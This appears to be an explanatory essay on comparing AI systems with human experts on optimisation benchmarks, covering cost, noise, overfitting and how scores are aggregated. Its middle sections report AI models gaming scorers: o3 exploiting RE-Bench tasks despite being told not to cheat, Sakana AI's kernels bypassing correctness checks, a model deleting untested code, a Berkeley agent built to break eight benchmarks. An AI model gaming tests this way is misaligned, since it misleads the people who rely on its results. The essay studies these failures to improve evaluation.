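On Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 35.56 percent, or 16 of 45 tasks solved. Running o4-mini cost $45.37, about $2.80 per solved task, while running Opus 4.1 cost $375.11, about $23.40 per solved task.

Comparisons between models can also involve unequal limits. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter asked how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done with more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The commenter understood that o3 could use 16 million tokens and Claude only 2 million, but accepted that the difference may not have mattered, because a larger limit helps only a model that would use it well.

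Money is often the only common unit for comparing the resources used by people and AI. Sakana AI's winning run cost about $1,300 in calls to other companies' models, or $325 per hour of the four-hour contest. That might be more than an expert would charge for the same time, but it is less than it would cost to hire 804 contestants to find the best one. The $1,300 excludes the cost of developing the agent, just as an expert's fee excludes the cost of her education. A buyer can ignore both costs unless they are passed on in the price.

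Hardware matters both when someone searches for a solution and when the finished solution runs. The firm has to test both courier planners on the same computer under the same time limit, since a planner with ten times the computing power can examine more routes. The expert and the system may also need equal computers while they write the planners, depending on what the firm wants to know. If it has to pay for the hardware, it can add that cost to the price of each planner. If it wants to know whose ideas are better, it should give the expert and the system the same hardware, because an expert who can test only ten ideas a day may lose to a system that tests ten thousand.

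### Familiarity, effort and AI tools

An expert in the field may still be new to the particular task. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the regular maintainers took to fix problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's repair still needed changes before METR could have used it. The AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. The experiment covered only five issues from one project, but it suggests that a system can match skilled newcomers and still be far behind the staff it would replace.

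People may also give up before their time runs out. On the tasks in HCAST, another METR collection, contractors earned bonuses for success and speed, which encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a better-paid task. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but when Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for them, as if they were a model, it came to about an hour and a half, which the researchers consider artificially low. An AI agent that keeps working until its limit could beat such a baseline partly through persistence. This was less likely on RE-Bench, because the experts had a fixed eight hours and instructions to score as high as possible.

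The two collections also had different rules on AI tools. METR excluded HCAST attempts in which people had used disallowed AI tools, but the RE-Bench experts could use AI tools. A win over experts with AI tools is more relevant to an employer whose staff already use them, while a comparison with unaided people is better for tracking AI against human ability over time, because unaided people's performance doesn't improve with every new model.

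Comparing the system with experts stops being useful if the experts' tools are too good. If the route planner can run the same system and measure its plans, she can submit its 95 km plan or improve on it, so the system can never beat her by much, however weak she is without it. The useful comparison is then between the system alone and the system with an expert, which shows whether the expert's work adds anything.

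### What should be equal for which question

| Question | What should be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who does better in this contest? | Problem, deadline, internet access, permitted submissions | Cost, computing power |
| Should a firm use the system or an expert? | Deadline and total cost | Number of attempts, hardware, tools |
| Which of two models is better value? | Cost, number of attempts, access to the scorer | Number of tokens, software around the model |
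| Has AI found a better solution than any on record? | Scorer and rules for a valid solution | Everything else |

Suppose the expert charges $100 an hour and each run of the system costs $40. Then $800 buys either eight hours of her time or twenty runs. For the courier firm's decision, it is fair to compare one eight-hour attempt by the expert with the best of twenty runs, even though the system gets more attempts. If each run cost $400, the fair comparison would be with the best of two.

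The firm should also compare the system with the expert it would hire, using the tools she normally uses. If she already maintains the firm's planner, a comparison with a contractor who has never seen the code would make the system look too good. If the firm is willing to spend more than $800, it needs both scores at several budgets, because the option that scores better at $800 may score worse at $3,200.

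## Is a score above the reference a real improvement?

A system can score above the reference without having a better solution, so the courier system's 95 km may not be a real improvement on the expert's 100 km. The measurement may have been lucky, the solution may work well on the test cases and little else, or the system may have exploited the scorer.

### Lucky measurements

The length of a route is the same each time it is calculated, but two timings of one program can differ by a few percent because the processor was warmer or busier during one of them. Suppose an expert's program and 100 programs from a system are all equally fast, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent. A developer who times each of the system's programs once and keeps the fastest will, on average, report that it is about 7.5 percent faster than the expert's. If she times that program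 again, the lead will probably disappear.

In practice some programs really are faster than others, so a measured lead is partly real. Suppose the true speeds vary around the expert's with a standard deviation of 4 percent, and both speeds and errors follow a normal distribution. The real share of a measured lead is then, on average,

4² / (4² + 3²) = 0.64

so a program that appears 10 percent faster than the expert's is probably about 6.4 percent faster. Best-of-k reporting also picks the highest of several scores, but without measurement error the run it picks really is the best one.

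*CudaForge* (2025) describes a system for writing GPU kernels and reports the fastest correct kernel among all candidates for each task. Anyone who selects results this way should time the chosen kernel again and publish the new timing.

The reference score should be measured as carefully as the candidates' scores. If a developer times the expert's program only once and gets a result 3 percent too slow, every candidate will look 3 percent better by comparison, however often she times the candidates. Averaging 100 timings of each program would reduce the random error from 3 to 0.3 percent.

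Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update of the GPU benchmark, reports that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds, so the delay in starting a kernel could make up most of the measured time. If starting takes 10 microseconds and a better kernel cuts the calculation from 4 microseconds to 2, the measured speed-up is 14/12, or 1.17, although the calculation is twice as fast. The lab enlarged the short tasks to make them take 1 to 15 milliseconds. One went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

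### Solutions that fit only the test cases

A planner can fit the test days without containing a finished route for any of them. If the system tries thousands of changes and keeps those that shorten the routes, some will help only because of where those days' parcels happened to go. A held-out test shows how much of the lead survives on other days:

| | Visible days | Held-out days |
|---|---|---|
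| Expert's planner | 100 km | 104 km |
| System's planner | 95 km | 103 km |

The system's routes are 8 km longer on the held-out days than on the visible ones, and the expert's are 4 km longer, so the system's lead falls from 5 km to 1 km. About half of the system's increase probably comes from harder days. The rest suggests that the system fitted the visible days.

GPU kernels can fit their tests in the same way. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that KernelBench tested each task on a single configuration of inputs, so a kernel could be fast and correct for that configuration and fail on others. That may not matter to a user who needs only that configuration, but it matters if the developers claim to have found a faster way to do the operation in general.

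*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the problem in thousands of runs in which agents optimised kernels and other algorithms. The researchers held back a set of realistic tasks for their own evaluation. They describe a central failure in which an agent improves an easily computed measure while the true objective stays the same or gets worse.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study such behaviour, hides a random 30 percent of each programming problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that passes the visible cases and fails the hidden ones deserves a closer look. But a program that fails on 5 percent of inputs would still pass all ten hidden cases about 60 percent of the time. Hidden cases from the same collection as the visible ones may also leave out the same unusual inputs.

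A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the firm tries fifty planners on the held-out days and buys the one with the shortest routes, it has selected for luck on those days, so it needs new days to find out how good that planner is.

### Exploiting the scorer

A route planner that fits the test days too closely still plans routes, but a system that exploits the scorer may do none of the work, so its score may be unrelated to the quality of its solution.

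METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 tried to do this. "Reward hacking" is a common name for exploiting a scorer. The counts include failed attempts:

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with an attempt to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | 28 | 12 (43%) |
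| Write a fast GPU kernel | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 128 | 39 (30%) |
| All HCAST tasks | 1,087 | 8 (0.7%) |

The rate on RE-Bench was about 41 times the rate on HCAST. METR suggests that the model could exploit RE-Bench more easily because it could see the entire scoring function, which may also have prompted it to try. RE-Bench's tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two collections. The comparison therefore can't show how much difference hiding the scoring function would make.

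METR excludes the successful exploits it finds from its reported results, but it may not find them all. On RE-Bench, it first inspected unusually high scores by hand. Where it found an exploit, it then read every run of that task and found many more attempts, many of which had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. HCAST caps scores at 1, so exploits don't stand out, and METR used another model to search the records for suspicious runs. Together, the two methods found five exploits in RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only two were found by both.

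It can also be unclear what counts as an exploit. METR left one RE-Bench task out of the table because o3 often used forbidden operations in it, and the scorer didn't always catch them. The model may have broken the rule to score higher, or it may have lost track of the instructions. The score is invalid either way, but only the first would be an attempt to exploit the scorer.

METR paid its human participants for high scores, so they too could have earned more by exploiting the scorer. METR knows of only one who did so in the way the models did, though a few started their clocks late. Exploits are therefore more likely to inflate a system's score than the human scores it is compared with.

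### Why false scores collect at the top

Designers check a scorer on solutions people have made. They can confirm that a weak program scores low, a good one scores high and a broken one scores nothing. But they may have no solution known to be valid that scores above the reference. If a system scores 3 where the expert scored 1, they can't compare its solution with an earlier one that deserved a 3.

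Valid solutions also become rarer as the score rises, because each further improvement is usually harder to find. An exploit that scores 3 may be no harder to find than one that scores 1. Suppose a system makes 1,000 runs on a task, and in 20 of them it exploits the scorer and scores above 3. The other 980 runs are valid, and 200 of those score above 1, but only 5 score above 3.

| Runs counted | Valid | Exploits | Share that is false |
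|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Score above 1 | 200 | 20 | 9% |
| Score above 3 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

Only 2 percent of the runs were exploits, but they produced 80 percent of the scores above 3. Even if a good reviewer caught 90 percent of the exploits and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the valid runs, an average of 2 exploits and 4.5 valid runs would remain above 3, so 31 percent of the remaining scores would still be false.

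Best-of-k reporting makes it more likely that the reported score comes from exploiting the scorer. If each run has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of fifty runs does is 64 percent. When that happens, the best of the fifty will usually be an exploit, because exploits outscore nearly all valid runs in this example.

The calculation assumes that exploits get very high scores, which isn't always true. GSO's developers used GPT-5 to look for exploits in models' attempts at its software speed-up tasks. According to their post *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, 30 percent of attempts were exploits on average, and 18 percent were exploits that passed the correctness tests. But only 1 to 5 percent also reached 95 percent of the human speed-up, because most of the tricks were crude and saved little time.

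Those figures are shares of all attempts, and successful attempts on GSO are rare. If 10 percent of a model's attempts counted as successes, and 3 percent of all its attempts were exploits that counted as successes, 30 percent of its successes would be false. When GSO's developers penalised exploits, o3 fell from second to sixth place and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fifth to tenth.

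### Sakana AI's withdrawn speed-ups

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI presented a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its graphics chips. The system used several language models to propose kernels, tested them and built on the fastest. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that it had matched or beaten ordinary PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. They reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, with some operations running at least 50 times as fast.

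Sakana AI also claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, but outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm its results. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had apologised by 24 February. Its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let it bypass the correctness check. Sakana AI had discarded some false results before publication, so its staff knew that the system could exploit the scorer, but they still missed other cases.

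In September the company's researchers published a revised paper with a stricter benchmark. Their updated system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. When they excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Lange and colleagues also describe kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

A few such results can dominate an average. The average speed-up was 3.13 across all 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 after the researchers excluded some of them. METR had identified about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark. If the researchers excluded 40, those tasks must have had an average speed-up of nearly 10.

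The remaining 1.49 suggests that the updated system did make many operations faster than ordinary PyTorch. But the researchers used newer models, fewer tasks and an average instead of a median, so the figure isn't a corrected version of the February ones.

### How to count an exploit

Evaluators who find an exploit have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model makes ten runs on a task, with four valid successes, three failures and three exploits. Its success rate is 40 percent if the exploits count as failures, 57 percent if the evaluators discard them and 70 percent if they count as successes.

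METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. Its estimates differed enormously:

| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
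| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts exploits as failures. This is reasonable, since the model didn't do the task, but it can underestimate the model's ability. A model that exploits the scorer might have solved the task if it had no other way to pass. When METR discarded these runs instead, it had no results for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

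Counting exploits as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means, which is a different ability from doing the task. The resulting figure was also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion was only partly independent of the developer.

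### Pass/fail tests have the same weakness

In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100 percent on five of them and roughly 100 percent on a sixth without solving any tasks. It scored about 98 percent on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

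The researchers blame a lack of isolation between the agents and the software that scores them. Their audit shows that an agent could get these scores by cheating, but not that the models on the leaderboards did. The Berkeley team designed its agent to find weaknesses, while an ordinary agent is told to do the tasks.

Another review of benchmarks of this kind, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reports implementation flaws in more than half of those it examined, including one that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

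On a pass/fail test, an exploit scores no higher than a valid success, so one false pass among 100 tasks adds just one percentage point. On an uncapped scale, one false speed-up of 101x among 100 tasks can raise the average from 1x to 2x. The false speed-up is easier to notice, though, because 101x looks more suspicious than a pass.

### Checking a high score

The simplest precaution is to tell the system not to cheat. METR tried four additions to the instructions for the fine-tuning task, running each version 20 times. o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", 95 percent when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and 70 percent with each of the other two additions. With so few runs, these differences could be chance, but none of the additions came close to solving the problem. The result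 is from 2025, and newer models may respond differently. However, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, says that several sources have seen such cases become more numerous and complex this year.

Repeated runs are a good check for luck but not for exploits, because a program that can trick the scorer once can usually do so every time and get a consistent false score. Hidden workloads help only if the system can't interfere with the software that runs them.

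**Independent re-measurement** can catch both kinds of error if the second team uses its own scorer. Running the original scorer on another computer may only reproduce the original flaw. Sakana AI had published its kernels, so outsiders could test them and find the problem within days. Outsiders can't run such tests when a company publishes only a score.

Some solutions are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the coordinates of the places can add up the length of Nagata's tour and confirm that it visits every place. But a kernel has to give correct results on more inputs than anyone could test. Lange and colleagues' stricter benchmark varies the inputs and starting states and times each kernel in several ways, which makes an undetected error less likely but still possible.

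Human review can find faults that tests miss. GSO's developers describe a model that sped up a program by deleting code needed for a feature the tests didn't check. A programmer reading the change could see that the feature was gone. The Stanford laboratory recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring kernel, even after running all the automatic checks.

But review takes time and expertise, and METR expects to lose some confidence in it as models improve. A reviewer who doesn't understand an unfamiliar method could reject a brilliant solution or accept a hidden exploit. Automatic reviewers take less human time but also make errors. Three that Lange and colleagues trained to spot different faults in kernels were right 73 to 82 percent of the time. GSO's developers checked hundreds of the exploits that their detector had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not exploits the detector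 missed.

A physical limit can show that a result is impossible without anyone having to understand the solution. The Stanford laboratory calculates from the maximum speed of an NVIDIA H100 that a certain matrix multiplication must take at least 0.138 milliseconds on that chip. If PyTorch takes 0.25 milliseconds, a valid kernel that does the standard calculation can be at most about 1.8 times as fast, so a claimed speed-up of 50 must be false.

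The limit doesn't help detect a false speed-up of 1.5. It assumes that the chip works perfectly, so well-written kernels usually take longer than the limit, and the laboratory advises suspicion even of results that come very close to it. The courier firm has the same problem with its 90 km bound. It can reject an 88 km plan immediately, but the bound doesn't show whether a 92 km plan delivers every parcel.

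## How do results on many tasks become one claim?

Suppose the courier firm asks the system to speed up four programs that an expert has already optimised. Each score is the speed of the system's version divided by the speed of the expert's. The scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 6.0, all valid. The system's version is slower than the expert's on three programs and six times as fast on the fourth. Whether the system did better overall depends on how the firm combines the four scores.

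### Six summaries of the same four scores

The geometric mean in the table is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of 1/score. The third column shows what happens if the system's fourth program is 60 times as fast as the expert's instead of 6 times.

| Summary | Result | With 60 instead of 6.0 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.95 | 15.45 | How many times as long would the expert's programs take in total, if the system's all took equally long? |
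| Median | 0.65 | 0.65 | How does the system do on a middling task? |
| Geometric mean | 1.06 | 1.88 | What is the typical speed-up, if twice as fast on one task cancels half as fast on another? |
| Harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.78 | How many times as fast is the system on all four jobs together, if the expert's programs all take equally long? |
| Mean with scores capped at 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | How close does the system come to the expert, with no credit for passing her? |
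| Win rate | 25% | 25% | How often does the system beat the expert? |

The mean and the harmonic mean both describe total running time, but for different workloads. If each of the expert's four programs takes an hour, they take 4 hours in total. The system's take 2 hours, 1 hour 40 minutes, 1 hour 26 minutes and 10 minutes, or about 5.3 hours in total, so the firm would lose time by switching. If each of the system's programs takes an hour, they take 4 hours in total and the expert's take 7.8, so switching would save the firm almost half the running time. A firm that knows how long its own programs run can add up the hours instead of using either average. It could also use the system's version of the fourth program and keep the expert's versions of the other three.

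Accuracy benchmarks avoid this problem because no item can count for more than 1, so the mean score is also the share of questions answered correctly. On an open-ended scored benchmark without a cap, the mean can exceed 1 even when the system loses on most tasks.

### Averaging ratios

The mean of several ratios can also make each side look better than the other. If the same four results are inverted to give the expert's speed relative to the system's, they become 2, 1.67, 1.43 and 0.17, with a mean of 1.32. By this measure, the system is on average 1.95 times as fast as the expert, and the expert is on average 1.32 times as fast as the system.

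Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this problem in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a 1986 article about comparing computers. The arithmetic mean of normalised running times could rank the machines differently depending on which one was the reference. They recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking with any reference. In the example, the geometric mean is 1.06 for the system and 1/1.06, or 0.94, for the expert.

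But the geometric mean doesn't measure the time anyone would save. The firm with four one-hour programs would lose more than an hour by using the system's versions, even though the geometric mean of their scores is above 1. A single failed task with a score of 0 also makes the geometric mean 0, and linear scores can be negative, which the geometric mean can't handle. Designers then have to choose a minimum score for failures, and that choice affects the result.

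Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues examined similar problems with Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Researchers usually reported the mean or median score over many games, often from a few runs per game. A few games with huge scores could dominate the mean, and the median would stay the same even if a system scored zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues ran several published systems 100 times each on 26 games and found that the median from a handful of runs varied enough to change which system looked better.

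They proposed the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. With only four scores it equals the median, 0.65, but with several hundred it uses far more of the data than the median. They also recommended publishing an interval with each result. To calculate one, researchers draw at random from their runs on each game, allowing repeats, and recalculate the summary. They do this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the summary depends on luck in the runs.

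The interquartile mean is useful for judging whether one training method is generally better than another. It is less useful for judging whether AI can ever greatly outperform experts, because it discards the tasks where AI did so.

### One lead, several ways to report it

A few large gains can still determine a published average. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares four agents that try to improve machine-learning models for scientific problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement over the baselines, at 10.4 percent. The paper attributes this to a few unusually large gains, including 64.4 percent on one benchmark and 46.4 percent on another. Opus gained 0.9 and 6.7 percent on two others, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both.

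The size of each gain depended partly on the units. The 64.4 percent gain came from cutting an error from 0.39 to 0.14. The 0.9 percent gain came from raising image quality from 29.03 to 29.30 decibels, a logarithmic unit. That rise corresponds to a squared error roughly 6 percent lower, so the same improvement would have counted about seven times as much in the average if the benchmark had reported squared error.

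Counting wins avoids the problem of tasks being scored in different units, but the result depends on how a win is defined. On *NatureBench*, requiring a 10 percent lead cut the best model's wins by more than half. In *Infrathon* (2026), which has 25 tasks that involve making AI software run faster, a win means finishing ahead of the five other models. Claude Opus 5.5 won 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra won six, but these wins don't show how either model compares with a human engineer.

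*Infrathon* also reports an average rank score, which was 91.2 for Claude and 75.2 for Astra. The published averages fit a scale that gives 100 points for first place and 20 fewer for each place below. On that scale, Claude beat about 4.6 of its five rivals on average, and Astra beat about 3.8. Astra came much closer to Claude on rank than on wins because second place earns 80 points but doesn't count as a win. Astra had the highest average rank on three tasks, each with a different winner.

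A threshold can also be so easy to meet that it hides differences between systems. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), 16 agents had to speed up 32 programs. GPT-6.1 Terra produced correct code for all 32 and scored 37.9 percent overall. Kimi K3 produced correct code for only 28 but scored 42.5 percent, so ranking the two by correctness would have reversed their order.

### FrontierCS 2

FrontierCS 2, the successor to the benchmark described at the start, has an unusually strict threshold. Mang and colleagues built all but one of its 48 tasks from published research in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. For each of these tasks, they deleted the part of a paper's released code that implemented the paper's contribution. An AI agent has to write a replacement that beats the deleted code.

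The agent gets five hours and no internet access, so it can't download the original. It may submit versions during the run and gets a score for each on development workloads, but it never sees the authors' score. At the end it picks one version, which the scorer also tests on held-out workloads, such as new database queries.

The agent's code counts as beating the authors' code, and so passes, only if it meets a threshold for every metric on every held-out workload. The thresholds are set from the authors' results, and some are slightly worse than what the authors achieved. One task, SVG-EAR, is to make an AI model generate videos faster. The agent's code must take at least 4 percent less time than the authors' code, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow bands around the authors' values. Code can therefore pass this task even if its image quality is slightly worse than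 the authors'.

A rule that requires every condition to be met becomes harder to satisfy as the number of conditions grows. If a version has a 97 percent chance of meeting each of 24 independent conditions, it has only a 48 percent chance of meeting them all. Real conditions aren't independent, since code that is fast on one workload is usually fast on the others. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes a task that Claude Opus 5.5 failed because of two of the 24 test articles, even though it had the best overall score of any agent.

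A failed run also doesn't show that the authors' code is better. If the agent's code is 30 percent faster but its images are slightly too poor to pass, neither version is better on both speed and image quality. The authors' code would also fail the SVG-EAR task, because passing requires a 4 percent speedup over that same code. The agent's pass rate therefore can't be compared with a human score of 100 percent.

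Mang and colleagues ran each of 12 agents once on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 percent of its runs, and every other agent passed fewer than half. Sixteen tasks had no passing run. Some of these may be too hard for current agents, but if each of the 12 agents had a 5 percent chance of passing a task, all 12 would still fail it 54 percent of the time.

SVG-EAR was one of the 16. Most agents produced videos faster than the paper's code on every clip, but none kept the image quality within all the bands. GPT-6 Astra came closest, failing on image quality in two clips. Its code was faster on every clip, and its output was, on average, closer than that of the paper's code to the result of the full calculation that both approximate. Many users would probably prefer Astra's version, although it counts as a failure.

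### Passes and scores on FrontierCS 2

The benchmark also scores every final version from 0 to 100, on a continuous scale defined separately for each task. Mang and colleagues subtract the authors' score from each of these and average the differences, so 0 means a tie. Most runs that scored above the authors still failed because they missed at least one threshold. Some runs passed with a score no higher than the authors'.

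Neither measure captures everything a user might care about. In a cryptography task, agents had to improve a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. Muse Wonder 1.0, a model from Meta, found a way to shrink each lookup by 27 percent, according to Faisal, far more than any other agent that passed. But a pass counts the same however large the saving, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller one. The researchers discovered Muse Wonder 1.0's idea only by reading its code.

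In another task, agents designed a circuit that decides which packet of data a network switch sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 got the highest score because its circuit was the fastest, but it was also the largest of the three that passed. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit was slower but about the same size as the original, which would matter to an engineer with little room on the chip.

To combine both kinds of result, Mang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places agents and tasks on one scale. For each metric, the chance that an agent beats the authors is

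σ(agent's strength + run effect − metric's difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, as in METR's time horizons. The run effect allows an agent to do better or worse on a particular run than its strength predicts. The model also takes account of how far each run's score was from the authors', so a near miss counts for more than a hopeless failure. The researchers report an agent's strength as its FrontierCS Capabilities Index, on which an agent 10 points ahead of another has 2.7 times the odds of beating any given metric.

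The run effect was large, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If an agent normally has an even chance of beating a metric, it would succeed 88 percent of the time in a run one standard deviation above average, and only 12 percent of the time in a run one standard deviation below. But each agent ran each task only once, so the run effect could reflect either luck in that run or how well the task suits the agent.

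Claude Opus 5.5 led this index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the pass rate put the 12 agents in almost the same order. The index's 90 percent intervals separate only agents whose scores are far apart. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first at the smallest budgets per run, although this depends on how the researchers priced its tokens.

The leaderboard has since grown to 20 models. Faisal gives these results for the top five, with a continuous score for three of them:

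| Model | Tasks passed, of 48 | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 26 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | – |

The three models with both a pass rate and a continuous score rank in the same order on each, but Opus passed four more tasks than Sonnet (8 percentage points), while their continuous scores differ by only 0.6. Faisal doesn't say which of the paper's measures the continuous score is, but he reports that the researchers consider the gap between the three to be within statistical noise. No model outside the top five passed more than 11 tasks, so the gap below GPT-6 Astra is much better established than the order above it.

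The order near the top has already changed once. In the paper, Gemini 4 Argon ranked fourth on the index and passed fewer than half of its runs, which is at most 23 tasks. On the newer leaderboard it has passed 26 tasks and is ahead of Astra. Two of its runs in the paper counted as failures because the provider refused them, but passing both would bring it to 25 at most, so the rest of the rise must have another cause, such as new runs.

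### 86 wins in 100 tasks

On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported a higher win rate from a different test. Each system received 100 working scientific programs and had up to 12 hours to improve each one using development data. Hidden test cases then determined the score. A system won a task if it scored higher than the expert solution.

| Model | Tasks won, of 100 |
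|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Claude won 72 of the tasks by more than five points. Even if measurement noise explained all 14 of its narrower wins, Claude would still have beaten the expert solution on 72 percent of tasks. Whether five points is a large lead depends on how the benchmark calculates its scores, which EconoTimes doesn't explain. It also doesn't name the benchmark or the people who built it, so readers can't check how strong the expert solutions were.

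The 86 and 58 percent figures don't show that Claude did worse against computer scientists than against other experts, because the tasks and the rules for winning differed. In the 100-task test, Claude started from a working program and only had to get a higher overall score. On FrontierCS 2, it had to replace deleted code and meet every threshold on every workload. Most FrontierCS 2 runs that scored above the authors failed to pass, so a rule based on overall score would have given Claude a higher win rate on that benchmark.

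### How much a win rate could vary

If a benchmark's n tasks are a random sample of some larger collection, and a system wins a share p of them, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 86 wins out of 100, the margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, so the system's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 93 percent. For 28 passes out of 48, the margin is 13.9 points, which gives a range from 44 to 72 percent. The first result is strong evidence that Claude would win most tasks of that kind, but the second doesn't establish that it would pass more than half.

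Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the same 100 tasks, and Claude won five more. Only the tasks that one model won and the other lost are evidence about which is better. The evidence for Claude would be strongest if Sol won nothing that Claude lost, so that they differed on exactly five tasks and Claude won all five. Two equally good models that differed on five tasks would split them 5–0, in one direction or the other, 6 percent of the time. Any other pattern of wins would be weaker evidence, so these results don't rule out that Sol is just as good.

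Claude's lead over GLM-5.3, by contrast, is unlikely to be luck. Claude won at most 33 tasks that GLM-5.3 lost, and GLM-5.3 won at most 14 that Claude lost. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 percent of the time.

*Accelerate Bench* makes this kind of comparison with continuous scores. It repeatedly draws 32 tasks at random from its set of 32, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between two agents' scores on each draw. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2 percent. The interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 18.2 points, so Claude is probably ahead, but its lead could be tiny. Below these two, the intervals didn't separate any agent from the next one in the ranking.

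The same method shows how fragile the firm's mean of 1.95 is. If the firm draws four scores at random from its four, with replacement, the 6.0 is missing in 32 percent of draws, and the mean is then at most 0.7. In all other draws it is at least 1.875. The system is faster than the expert on average only if the fourth program is among those tested.

### One run per task

The margin of 6.8 points allows for luck in both the choice of tasks and the runs, but with one run per task, we can't tell how much each contributes. Claude might win the same 86 of the 100 tasks every time, or it might have an 86 percent chance of winning each task. In the first case, a second run would change nothing. In the second, a user who ran each task twice and could recognise the better result would beat the expert 98 percent of the time.

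Repeated runs can separate them. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw one success in 15 runs across five tasks, on a task that their agent attempted three times. If they had run each task only once, they would have had a one in three chance of seeing that success, and would have reported a success rate of either 20 percent or zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 long programming tasks that models attempt five times each. The headline figure is the average, but the benchmark's site also gives the best and worst of the five attempts, which show how far a user can rely on a single run.

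Intervals based on repeated runs have the opposite limitation, because they show how much a rate would change if the agent tried the same tasks again, but not how it would do on different tasks. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports intervals of this kind for success rates on 85 scientific programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 67.1 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 64.6 and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1. The paper warns against treating this ranking as settled, because Fable made only one attempt per task and the intervals of the other two overlap.

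Running each task once is still a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. According to Faisal, one full evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCS 2 costs about $1,400, so five runs per task would cost about $7,000. If researchers can afford 100 runs and want to estimate an average win rate, running 100 tasks once is better than running 20 tasks five times. In the extreme case, where a system always wins half the tasks and always loses the rest, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 tasks and 22 points with 20, no matter how many times each task is run.

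### What the margin of error leaves out

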